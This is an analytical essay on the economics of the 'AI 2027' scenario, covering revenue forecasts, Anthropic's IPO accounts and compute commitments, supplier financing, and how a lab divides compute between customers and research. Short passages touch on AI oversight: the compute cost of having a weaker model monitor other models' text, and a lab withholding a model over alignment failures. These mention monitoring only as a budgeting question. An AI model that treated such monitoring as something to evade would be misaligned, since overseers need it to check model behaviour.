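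The first of these matters most for the revenue forecast. The $62.6 billion depends on agents that can do whole jobs, so if those agents arrive two years late, most of the revenue will too. The forecast revenue also adds to the doubt about resources, because a lab earning $100 billion a year from customers has a strong reason to keep serving them.

The May forecast now looks too cautious. In 2026, FutureSearch expected OpenAI's run rate to reach $63–68 billion at the end of the year and then grow by 20% to 25% a quarter, which would put it at $91–106 billion in mid-2027.

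### The objections and Dean's reply

Randaly raised three objections to the revenue forecast, and Dean answered them in the comments under the post.

One objection was that Dean's $140 billion for 2027 exceeds what OpenAI expected to earn in 2029. Dean replied that OpenBrain's revenue is roughly the highest among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind's AI business, xAI and the rest, so he isn't forecasting OpenAI's in particular. He added that AI 2027 describes fast progress, and that $140 billion might even be conservative given such progress. He agreed that it would be a poor median forecast across all possibilities.

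The point about the maximum is correct. The largest of several uncertain revenues is likely to be higher than the revenue of any one company picked in advance. How much higher depends on how the companies' revenues are related. In the Gradient Flow interview, Schwarz gave a 90% interval for OpenAI's 2027 revenue of about $10 billion to $90 billion, which leaves about a 5% chance that it exceeds $90 billion. Suppose that four labs each had a 5% chance of passing $90 billion. The chance that at least one does is 5% if they all succeed or fail together, 19% if their chances are independent, and 20% if one lab's success rules out the others'. Giving all four the same chance is generous, since OpenAI was well ahead in sales at the time. Taking the maximum can therefore make such a high figure more likely, but it remains unlikely. Dean needs his other premise, fast progress, to make it a central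 estimate.

The maximum also has to be taken over companies' total revenues. FutureSearch's breakdown includes $14.5 billion from ChatGPT subscribers, which another lab wouldn't receive if it led in agents. That lab would have to sell even more agents, or more of something else, to reach the same total.

Dean also concedes, in a footnote to his reply, that the company with the most capable AI may not be the one with the most revenue. The forecast could still correctly predict the largest AI revenue of any company. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's sales help pay for its lead. If one company has the most sales and another has the best research, the company with the most sales couldn't fill OpenBrain's role.

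OpenAI's own projections have become weak evidence for either side because they change so much. The growth rates that Epoch AI reports from the company, applied to 2025 revenue of $13 billion, give about $60 billion in 2027 and $96 billion in 2028. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025) describes OpenAI's chief executive hinting in late 2025 at $100 billion by 2027. A few months later, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) attributed that forecast to a person familiar with the matter. Randaly could fairly treat the 2025 projection as a ceiling, since a company that is raising money has reasons to project high, but OpenAI was soon giving higher figures.

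Randaly objected that FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying users for April 2025 when the real number was 20 million. Dean thought the exact breakdown mattered much less than the broad argument that prices times subscribers could plausibly reach $100 billion, given how good the agents would be. Randaly agreed that agents account for most of the growth, but replied that if the forecasters overstated growth in the only period anyone could check, they had probably overstated it elsewhere.

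Dean is right about the arithmetic. Cutting the consumer line by the same proportion lowers the 2027 total by less than $4 billion. If the error applies to every line, the total falls to $73 billion, and nearly two thirds of the reduction is in agents. It is hard to say how far one error should carry over to the other lines. FutureSearch's earlier record is mixed. Its own *OpenAI's Financials* reports that its 2024 estimate of 7.7 million ChatGPT Plus subscribers was about right, but that it put ChatGPT Teams, a plan for businesses, at 900,000 when the likely number was about 100,000. The Teams error seems more worrying than the one Randaly found, because replacement workers would also be sold to businesses.

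The last objection was that the forecast needs something close to a monopoly in agents. Randaly saw no reason to expect one, since businesses buy differently from consumers and OpenAI had no significant technical advantage. Dean replied that a monopoly isn't necessary. OpenBrain has a significant lead in the scenario and could plausibly turn that lead into a large market share.

Dean has a point about the size of the market. If OpenBrain had half of all agent sales, the industry would be selling $125 billion of agents a year, which is about a quarter of the US wage bill for those three occupations and a much smaller part of the world's pay for office work. But a near-monopoly protects the price, and halving the price would take $31 billion off the $100 billion forecast. Schwarz, whose company drew up the breakdown, sided with Randaly on this. He told Gradient Flow that reaching $100 billion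 in four years would require "monopolistic dominance", and he thought a technical lead gained one month could be gone the next.

Timing is the weakest part of Dean's answer. Randaly pointed out that OpenBrain's lead is only three to nine months, while selling software to a large company on a contract worth at least $100,000 often takes longer. The people who choose the software may never use it and often care about things other than quality. This may be too pessimistic for agents that a programmer can try in an afternoon, but it fits a customer service department deciding whether to replace its staff.

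The scenario's release dates make the problem worse, because OpenBrain releases nothing major between Agent-1-mini in late 2026 and Agent-3-mini in July 2027. Dean defends the $100 billion by citing the quality of the agents OpenBrain will be able to offer. But a customer who signs in June 2027 can't buy Agent-2 or Agent-3, so most of a $100 billion run rate at that date would have to come from a cheap model more than six months old.

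## Who pays for the compute: customers, investors or suppliers

Suppose OpenBrain's sales arrive as forecast. They still have to pay for its compute, and a simple cash budget shows whether they can. Take the scenario's revenue for each year, subtract the cost of compute, subtract everything else the lab spends, and ask who supplies whatever is missing. A quick first test is to divide compute cost by revenue. If the result is above 1, customers don't cover even the compute. Dean's yearly figures for the leading company give these ratios:

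| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost ÷ revenue | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Sales cover compute only from 2026, or from 2027 if OpenBrain earns the lower figure of $35 billion in 2026.

A real lab also pays its staff, including its sales force, the partners who resell its products and, once it makes a profit, taxes. OpenBrain has 11% of its revenue left for these costs in 2026 and 29% in 2027. If they exceed that, it still needs outside money in the years when it appears self-funding in the table.

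### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026, published before its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public), gives real figures to compare. The 2025 costs below are from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and the half-year figures are from Hindustan Times.

| | First half 2025 | All of 2025 | First half 2026 |
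|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2B | $4.6B | $16.3B |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3B | $7.3B | $8.95B |
| Other operating costs | $0.9B | $5.3B | $8.0B |
| Operating result | –$2.1B | –$8.1B | –$0.7B |
| Compute ÷ revenue | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.55 |

(The ratios, the other costs and the 2025 operating result are calculations added here.)

Anthropic's compute ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.55 in a year, well below the 0.9 that Dean expected of the leader in 2026. By this measure, revenue from customers covered the compute bill sooner than in the scenario. But other costs came to another 49% of revenue, and the company still made a small operating loss over the half-year. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.2 billion, up from $120 million a year earlier, mostly because of fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. Those fees grow with sales, so a lab can't expect them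 to shrink as a share of revenue.

If OpenBrain's other costs also took 49% of its revenue, its $5 billion surplus in 2026 would become a deficit of about $17 billion, and its $40 billion surplus in 2027 would become a deficit of about $29 billion. Over the five years in Dean's table, it would need roughly $60 billion from outside. These estimates are rough, because the 49% comes from one company in one half-year, and Anthropic's other costs exceeded its revenue in 2025. Still, $60 billion is much less than real investors have given Anthropic.

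Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, but the company lost $567 million. Demand exceeded its contracted capacity, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) describes as much more expensive than its long-term contracts. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

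Cash flow is the best figure for judging whether a lab is running out of money, because accounting charges can make its losses misleading. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion reflected the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for its shares. Its operating loss was $0.7 billion, and its cash flow, according to thezvi, was positive by $3.9 billion.

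### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published accounts like these. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, so outsiders must estimate its budget from press reports. The closest figure to an actual compute ratio for OpenAI is the 1.5 for 2024 in Dean's table, which is based on a newspaper report of the company's expected computing spending that year. At that ratio, customers covered about two thirds of the compute bill, and investors had to cover the rest along with all other costs.

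OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in July 2026, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Yet Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic made its first operating profit. Unless those losses were mainly accounting charges, OpenAI still needed outside money. Revenue alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab can reinvest, and a scenario that gives only a revenue figure omits the lab's costs and outside funding.

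### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Labs haven't yet received most of the compute that matters to a forecast. Anthropic has signed contracts for future compute, but the reported totals range from $417 billion to $901 billion, mainly because they cover different contracts.

The lowest total, from Hindustan Times, counts agreements made since the end of 2025. The Korea Times gives $518 billion and describes it as spending planned for the coming year, which can't be right because it is more than six times what Anthropic earns in a year. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian report that also relies on Reuters, spreads the same $518 billion over ten years. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives $637 billion, the sum of the contracts with seven named suppliers.

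In amended filings, Anthropic reported total purchase and lease obligations of $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10, mostly for compute. The later figure is the best one to use, but the supplier amounts below are parts of the November 2 total. They come mainly from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
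|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161B | Leases of chips and equipment |
| Google | At least $121.3B, to 2033 | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5B, into 2029 | Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice from March |
| Amazon | $110B, to 2036 | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9B | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
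| Nscale | $44.6B, to 2033 | Rented Nvidia chips |
| Lambda | $41.3B, to 2034 | Rented Nvidia chips |
| All others | About $252B | – |

(The last row is a subtraction.)

The seven named contracts total $644 billion. The total is $637 billion, Kahawatungu's figure, if the Google contract is counted at the $114.5 billion Anthropic first gave. So Kahawatungu's figure is accurate for these contracts but leaves out more than a quarter of the obligations.

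Anthropic may never have to pay about $214 billion of the November 2 total, because that portion depends on conditions, such as a supplier getting its own financing, or comes with a right to cancel. The remaining $680 billion or so is more firmly committed. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that even the three big cloud contracts, which Anthropic must honor regardless of use, cost it money only as the suppliers deliver capacity. Anthropic also expects to pay for $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips and more than $20 billion of AMD's, which the total excludes.

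About half of Anthropic's compute commitments fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That half comes to $451.6 billion, including $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026. Payments would therefore average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, then about $30 billion a year until 2045.

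The first year's $70.7 billion is 87% of Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion, almost exactly Dean's ratio for 2026. The low ratio of 0.55 in the first half may therefore have been temporary, because sales grew faster than suppliers could deliver chips. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI unit about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about twice the roughly $1.5 billion a month it spent on all its compute in the first half of 2026. Whether the ratio rises depends on how much revenue grows by then.

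### Suppliers as lenders and shareholders

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also help it pay for compute by investing in it. When Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets. After Anthropic's IPO, Google's parent, Alphabet, held nearly 10% of the company and Amazon held close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

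Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's investment comes back to it as payment for computing. They are partly right, but Amazon's $25 billion would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to spend with it, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors. The circularity also inflates Amazon's sales rather than Anthropic's, so it is a bigger problem for estimates of AI demand based on cloud companies' growth than for those based on Anthropic's own revenue.

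Lease financing is harder to see in a lab's accounts. In a deal Broadcom announced on October 26, banks and the investment firm Blackstone provide $63 billion to a new company, which buys Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. Deliveries are expected to start in 2027. Anthropic doesn't borrow the money, but its lease payments have to repay it.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which summarizes Fortune. Suppose $50 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom's guarantee covers the lenders up to $36.25 billion, so Broadcom pays $16.25 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $13.75 billion. The resale price could be low because the chips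 are designed for Google's systems, and fewer companies can use them than can use Nvidia's.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money for its lease payments by buying up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The terms get worse if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, which is when it would most need the money. The interest rate would rise from 9% to 13%, adding $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also take its repayment in shares at 85% of the market price, so Anthropic would hand over $49 billion of shares to settle $42 billion of debt.

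In a scenario, supplier finance lets a lab get chips well before its sales could pay for them. Dean's OpenBrain already relies on this in 2026. It rents hardware that costs $200 billion, which someone else has to raise, and *AI 2027* doesn't say what would happen if they couldn't.

### Revenue as evidence for investors

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. thezvi concludes that the company has spent very little, and the difference is only $9.4 billion. Its revenue up to that date was about $21 billion. If customers paid promptly, Anthropic had spent about $30 billion in total, with customers covering roughly two thirds and investors about a third.

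Customers have paid for most of Anthropic's past compute, while investors' money backs its future compute. A supplier is unlikely to build data centers for a ten-year contract unless it thinks the customer will be able to pay. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $20 billion in hand, which would not have reassured suppliers about commitments of $900 billion. It then added $111 billion in six months, of which less than $4 billion came from its own cash flow. Investors supplied the rest because Anthropic's revenue led them to expect much more.

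The IPO allows a rough estimate of this effect. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or $18.50 for each dollar of its October run rate. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had received $91.6 billion from the offering and $26 billion more from a sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. If its run rate had been $10 billion lower and investors had paid the same multiple, the same shares would have brought in about $14.5 billion less. The lost sales would have provided only about $5 billion a year for compute after other costs. By this estimate, a sales shortfall reduces a lab's money for compute nearly three times as much through investors as through customers in the first year. The real effect is probably larger, because investors pay a lower multiple for a slower-growing company.

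Any scenario where a lab's compute grows faster than its sales could fund also assumes, separately from revenue growth, that investors stay confident. Investors might lose confidence even while revenue rises, for example because they expect a price war or because interest rates go up. The lab could then grow only as fast as its own sales allowed, after paying for what it had already ordered. It could also lose capacity it could afford, since its suppliers borrow too. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that if suppliers can't get financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

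By November 19, 2026, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An analyst WGCU interviewed attributed the pressure on AI shares to worries about a bubble and about how companies were financing AI. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* reports that chipmakers and cloud companies had come under pressure over their valuations, the cost of AI infrastructure and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

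Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final total was 1.127 billion shares at $83, including the banks' option to buy extra and a small part sold by its founders and other holders. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day. The valuation was at the bottom of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range that people familiar with the deal had given Mint, so doubts about AI spending may have had some effect on the price. Anthropic still raised nearly $118 billion in a few days in a falling market, which is more than OpenBrain's entire compute bill for 2027.

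This is good evidence that outside funding can sustain a leading lab through a moderate fall in the market, but weaker evidence about a severe fall or a lab whose revenue has stopped growing. Anthropic had sales of $17 billion in its latest quarter, nearly four times its sales for all of 2025.

### When revenue doubles instead of tripling

On a podcast in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a lab could ruin itself by buying too much compute. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that if growth comes a year late, or is fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

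Smaller forecasting errors can also cause losses. A hypothetical lab with revenue of $20 billion this year expects that to triple next year, so it signs contracts for compute worth 70% of expected sales, the same ratio as OpenBrain's in 2027. Its other costs are 25% of actual revenue. If revenue only doubles, to $40 billion, the lab owes $42 billion for compute and $10 billion for everything else, and it loses $12 billion.

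| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60B | $40B |
| Compute already contracted | $42B | $42B |
| Other costs | $15B | $10B |
| Left over | +$3B | –$12B |
| Compute ÷ revenue | 0.70 | 1.05 |

Doubling revenue in a year is extraordinary for a company of this size, yet the lab still has to raise another $12 billion. If it has also signed for the following year's compute on the same expectation, it owes $126 billion for that year. Even if revenue doubles again to $80 billion, other costs take $20 billion, leaving a shortfall of $66 billion.

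Anthropic's compute bills are fixed, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Meta, one of its largest customers, has been trying to use Claude less as it develops its own models.

A lab can protect itself by ordering less compute than it expects to need. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a growth rate near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can meet its obligations if demand is weak. If its forecasts are sound, demand should exceed the plan about nine times in ten. When that happens, the company will have to turn customers away or pay extra for compute at short notice. The $5 billion of expensive compute in the third quarter fits the second case well.

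Ordering too little compute costs our hypothetical lab less than ordering too much. Suppose it signs for $28 billion of compute, enough for doubled revenue, and demand triples. It needs another $14 billion worth, which costs $21 billion if short-term compute is 50% more expensive. With other costs of $15 billion, it spends $64 billion against revenue of $60 billion and loses $4 billion, compared with $12 billion if it orders too much. It could also turn away the extra customers and make a $2 billion profit, on revenue of $40 billion and other costs of $10 billion, but those customers might go to a rival and not come back.

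Commitments of $900 billion do not seem cautious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, and that the company could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation. The first point seems right, since at the first half's compute ratio of 0.55, a bill of $117 billion a year corresponds to revenue of about $213 billion.

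But Anthropic could survive without that growth for longer than this suggests. Suppose its sales stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year and costs other than compute kept taking 49% of sales. It would have about $41 billion a year for compute, or $175 billion by the end of 2030. Adding the $132 billion it held in September and the $118 billion from November gives $425 billion, against $452 billion of commitments due by then. Its suppliers' notes could cover the $27 billion gap, though on worse terms if it missed the revenue conditions. By then it would have spent all its cash, bought no new compute, and still owe about $450 billion after 2030. But it would have avoided the quick bankruptcy Amodei described, mainly because investors had supplied so much money in advance.

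Over-commitment can also leave a lab's researchers with more compute than planned when sales are weak, for as long as investors or suppliers are willing to cover the loss. Suppose the lab in the table had intended half of its $42 billion of compute for customers. If it sells a third less than planned, it needs only $14 billion of compute to serve them instead of $21 billion. It has already contracted for the other $7 billion, so unless it can rent those chips to somebody else, it may as well give them to its researchers.

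## Selling agents or keeping the compute for research

A lab that has ordered too much compute can give the surplus to its researchers without losing sales, but OpenBrain has no surplus in 2027. Its agents sell well, and each chip that runs an experiment could be running an agent for a paying customer. So when Dean forecasts how OpenBrain divides its compute, he is also forecasting how much income it will give up for faster research.

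### How OpenBrain divides its compute

The last column follows the "race" ending.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
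| External deployment | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |

The first four rows together make up internal use, which rises from 65% in 2024 to 83% at the end of 2027.

Compute for experiments grows the most, because Dean expects AI systems to take over the researchers' work. A lab with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers has more ideas than it can test, so the compute for testing them becomes the bottleneck. Running the AI researchers takes only 6% of compute throughout 2027, because adding more would produce more untested ideas and take chips away from experiments. In 2024 the share was 1%, which Dean estimates was enough for each OpenAI employee to have a model working for about 16 minutes a day.

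Training runs' share of compute falls by half because OpenBrain does no large pre-training run in 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenBrain instead spends the year on post-training, which improves its existing model by setting it tasks and rewarding good results. Post-training needs a lot of practice material, so generating synthetic data still uses more than a fifth of the compute.

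Monitoring means using a model that needs less compute to check what other models read and write. Dean's rule of thumb is that the monitor checks half the text and uses a tenth as much compute per token as the model it monitors. That works out to about 1% of compute in 2027, so the 3% to 4% in his table is more than his rule requires.

External deployment's share of compute shrinks because internal work becomes more important and because OpenBrain delays releasing its best models, which speed up its own research so much. The number of chips serving customers still rises from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 2.2 million in the third quarter of 2027. In the fourth quarter it drops to just under 2 million, the only time in the forecast that OpenBrain takes chips away from customers. Until then, it gives them a smaller part of each increase.

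### Income from each serving chip

Dean doesn't calculate how much each of those chips earns, but his tables contain everything needed to do it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| H100-equivalents serving customers | 82,500 | 300,000 | 1.12M | 1.8M |
| Revenue per serving H100-equivalent | $48,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $78,000 |
| Cost of serving ÷ revenue | 50% | 34% | 25% | 12% |

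(The last three rows are calculations added here. The cost of serving is the external share of the compute cost in Dean's financial table.)

Income per chip declines gradually until 2026 and then almost doubles in 2027, even though OpenBrain keeps its best models for internal use that year. If 2026 revenue is $35 billion, the scenario's lower figure, income per chip is $31,000 that year and has to rise two and a half times. If sales stay at a run rate of $50 billion until Agent-3-mini comes out in July, income per serving chip is about $32,000 a year in the first half of 2027 and has to be $112,000 a year in the second.

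Better hardware could explain some of this. If the specialized chips that Dean imagines for 2027 were used to serve customers, their extra memory bandwidth would let each H100-equivalent do about twice as much work. But Dean expects OpenBrain to use them for its own AI researchers. Nvidia's B200, a more typical chip, has slightly less bandwidth per H100-equivalent than the H100.

A smaller model would help more. In the second quarter of 2027, Dean has OpenBrain running 400,000 AI researchers on 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two copies for every three H100-equivalents. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much to use as Agent-3. If that reflects the cost of running it, one H100-equivalent could run nearly seven copies. To earn $78,000 a year from that H100-equivalent, OpenBrain would have to charge about $970 a month for each copy. That is about half the $2,000 a month that OpenAI reportedly planned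 to charge for its low-end agents, and each copy would work around the clock.

OpenBrain could reach $78,000 without charging an absurd price, but a copy costs it only about $1,400 a year in compute. A second lab with a similar agent could charge $3,000 and still more than cover its compute, and in the story several American labs have strong models by July. The 75% gross margin that FutureSearch gives for OpenAI's API in 2024 means that customers paid four times what it cost to serve them. OpenBrain's customers pay more than eight times the cost in 2027. If they paid four times the cost, the chips OpenBrain sets aside for customers that year would bring in about $67 billion, less than half the forecast.

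Prices could stay high if the other labs also kept most of their compute for research, because no lab would then have enough serving chips to start a price war, however good its agents were. AI 2027 doesn't make this argument, but the argument may be the best defense of its revenue figure, since the other labs are in the same race and have similar reasons to keep chips for research.

### A rule for moving chips

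A lab should move a chip from customers to research as long as the expected value of the faster progress exceeds the income it loses. In symbols, let C be the lab's total compute and s the share it sells. R is the income from the chips that serve customers, and V is the value of what the remaining chips do for research. The lab wants to make

R(sC) + V((1 − s)C)

as large as possible. At the best value of s, one more chip would add the same amount to either term. The price of the chip doesn't matter, because the lab pays for it whichever way it uses it.

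Average income per chip is a poor guide to how much income a lab loses when it moves chips from customers to research. The lab gives priority to the customers who pay the most, so the chips it moves were probably earning less than the average.

In the fourth quarter of 2027, OpenBrain sells 13% of its compute. If it had kept to its 2026 share of 28%, it would have another 2.25 million H100-equivalents serving customers. How much they would earn depends on demand.

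| If OpenBrain sold the extra capacity | Extra income in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Each extra chip earns the 2027 average ($78,000 a year) | $44B |
| Each extra chip earns the 2026 average ($40,000 a year) | $23B |
| All prices fall by a third to attract enough buyers | $17B |
| All prices fall by 54% | Nothing |

The first row assumes that OpenBrain could more than double its sales without cutting its price, so $44 billion is close to a maximum. In the last row, the lower price cancels out the extra sales, so OpenBrain gives up no revenue by keeping the chips for research.

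Selling the extra capacity would leave research with 68% of the compute instead of 83%, a cut of 18%. If the whole cut fell on experiments, they would lose 43% of their compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers one way to convert this into a delay. It measures AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. It models the time horizon as growing in proportion to the growth of compute. OpenBrain's compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, so it makes up for an 18% cut in about two months. On that model, the sale would eventually leave OpenBrain's research about two months behind where it would have been.

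A two-month delay would use up most of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a nine-month lead. The delay would be longer in AI 2027, where AI systems that do research can speed up their own improvement. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such runaway loop occurs.

The final step is to put a value on two months. If OpenBrain were worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its IPO, $44 billion would be 3% of its value. Keeping the chips for research would be worthwhile if it raised the company's expected value by more than that. A lab that believed it was months away from superhuman AI would readily keep the chips, but one that expected a rival to catch up anyway, or that needed cash for next month's compute bill, might well prefer to sell agents.

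### Reasons to sell and reasons to hold back

Sales provide the income in the table and also help investors judge how much to invest next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will fund compute in steps, waiting to see the returns from a released product before deciding on the next, larger step. A lab that kept its best model internal would be asking them to fund the next step without seeing the results of the last one. OpenBrain can show investors Agent-1-mini's sales during the first half of 2027, but these are weak evidence of how much Agent-3 would earn.

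Customers also help a lab improve its products. *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), by the investment research firm Morningstar, argues that leading labs benefit from a flywheel, in which usage leads to better models and tools, which attract more usage. It also concedes the skeptics' evidence that rival models are converging, prices have collapsed and customers can switch almost without friction on third-party platforms. Easy switching is a reason to keep selling good models, since a lab that stops for eight months could lose its users and whatever it learned from them. But it also weakens the flywheel, because customers may leave before they give the lab much of an advantage.

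The main argument for holding back is Dean's, that the chips do more good in research. Another is secrecy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Followers train on the outputs of released models (distillation), copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy similar training data at a lower price. If American labs held their models for six more months, Chinese labs would be learning from material six months older, and the gap might not change much.

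This argument works best when all the leading labs wait. If OpenBrain alone holds back its model, followers can still learn from whatever the second-best lab has released, so OpenBrain gives up sales for a smaller gain in secrecy. ChinaTalk also argues against reserving too much compute for research, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A lab that gives up a big part of its research compute therefore loses less ground than one might expect.

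OpenBrain also cites safety as a reason to withhold a model, as real labs have. A lab may have good reason not to sell a model that could help an attacker or that doesn't follow instructions reliably. But these risks aren't a reason to use the same model for research inside the company, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. They also don't determine how many chips customers should get, because the lab can keep serving them an older model with as much compute as before.

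### What real labs have done

Outsiders know little about how labs divide their compute, and most of the evidence is about OpenAI in 2024. Dean estimated the share of OpenAI's compute that served external users from the amount of text its models handled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Allowing for growth and for users' input, Dean arrived at an average of 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day over the year, which would occupy about 75,000 H100s. The estimate involves several guesses, including how efficiently OpenAI used the chips.

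Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion to run models for users. That makes the external share of spending about 29%, close to the 33% in Dean's table.

Epoch AI's estimate fits the rest of the table less well. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments and other work, rather than to the final training runs of released models. Dean gives 40% of all compute to training runs and 4% to experiments, but the two training runs he describes to support his 40% would have used only about 22% of OpenAI's compute over the year. Some of what he counts as training was therefore probably experimental. This doesn't change the amount available for customers, but a real lab was already using much more than Dean's 4% on experiments in 2024, so the ninefold rise in the experiments' share would be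 smaller.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 provide a rough check on OpenBrain's figures for that year. If Anthropic used 28% of its compute for customers, as OpenBrain does, serving them cost $2.5 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill, or 15% of revenue. If serving them cost 25% of revenue, as it does for OpenBrain, customers took up 46% of the compute. So Anthropic either earned a much higher margin on its sales than OpenBrain or gave customers a much larger share of its compute. Morningstar says that, across the labs, demand for running models is growing faster than the cost of training and research. In OpenBrain's case, the share of compute used for customers falls.

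Anthropic's customers still faced shortages. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest Claude users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours. A lab that always put customers first would have used some of its research chips to serve them at those hours.

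Moving compute between research and deployment may not be easy. ChinaTalk quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI compute, as saying that the two compete for chips inside leading labs, and wondering whether labs run experiments at night when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that the trade-off is much less flexible, because each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips fully busy day and night. Both can be right, since research and deployment could compete for chips when a lab sets its budgets, which then stay fixed. That fits Dean's table, in which the shares change only once a quarter.

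Anthropic's spending in the third quarter is better evidence of how it values research. It could have met the extra demand by taking chips from its researchers, but Infobae reports that it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Unless technical or contractual obstacles prevented it from moving the chips, Anthropic must have thought the research was worth at least the price of that compute. It also thought the customers were worth keeping. With $132 billion in hand, it could afford to pay extra rather than choose between them. OpenBrain might do the same, but there may not be many chips left to buy in a forecast where the largest labs crowd out most other users of compute.

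OpenAI provides the clearest case of a company holding back a model. Zvi reported in *AI #188*, at the start of October 2026, that OpenAI had pulled what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning the model didn't reliably behave as its developers intended. OpenAI instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presented as approaching Astra's quality at a much lower price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. About seven weeks later, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra was out.

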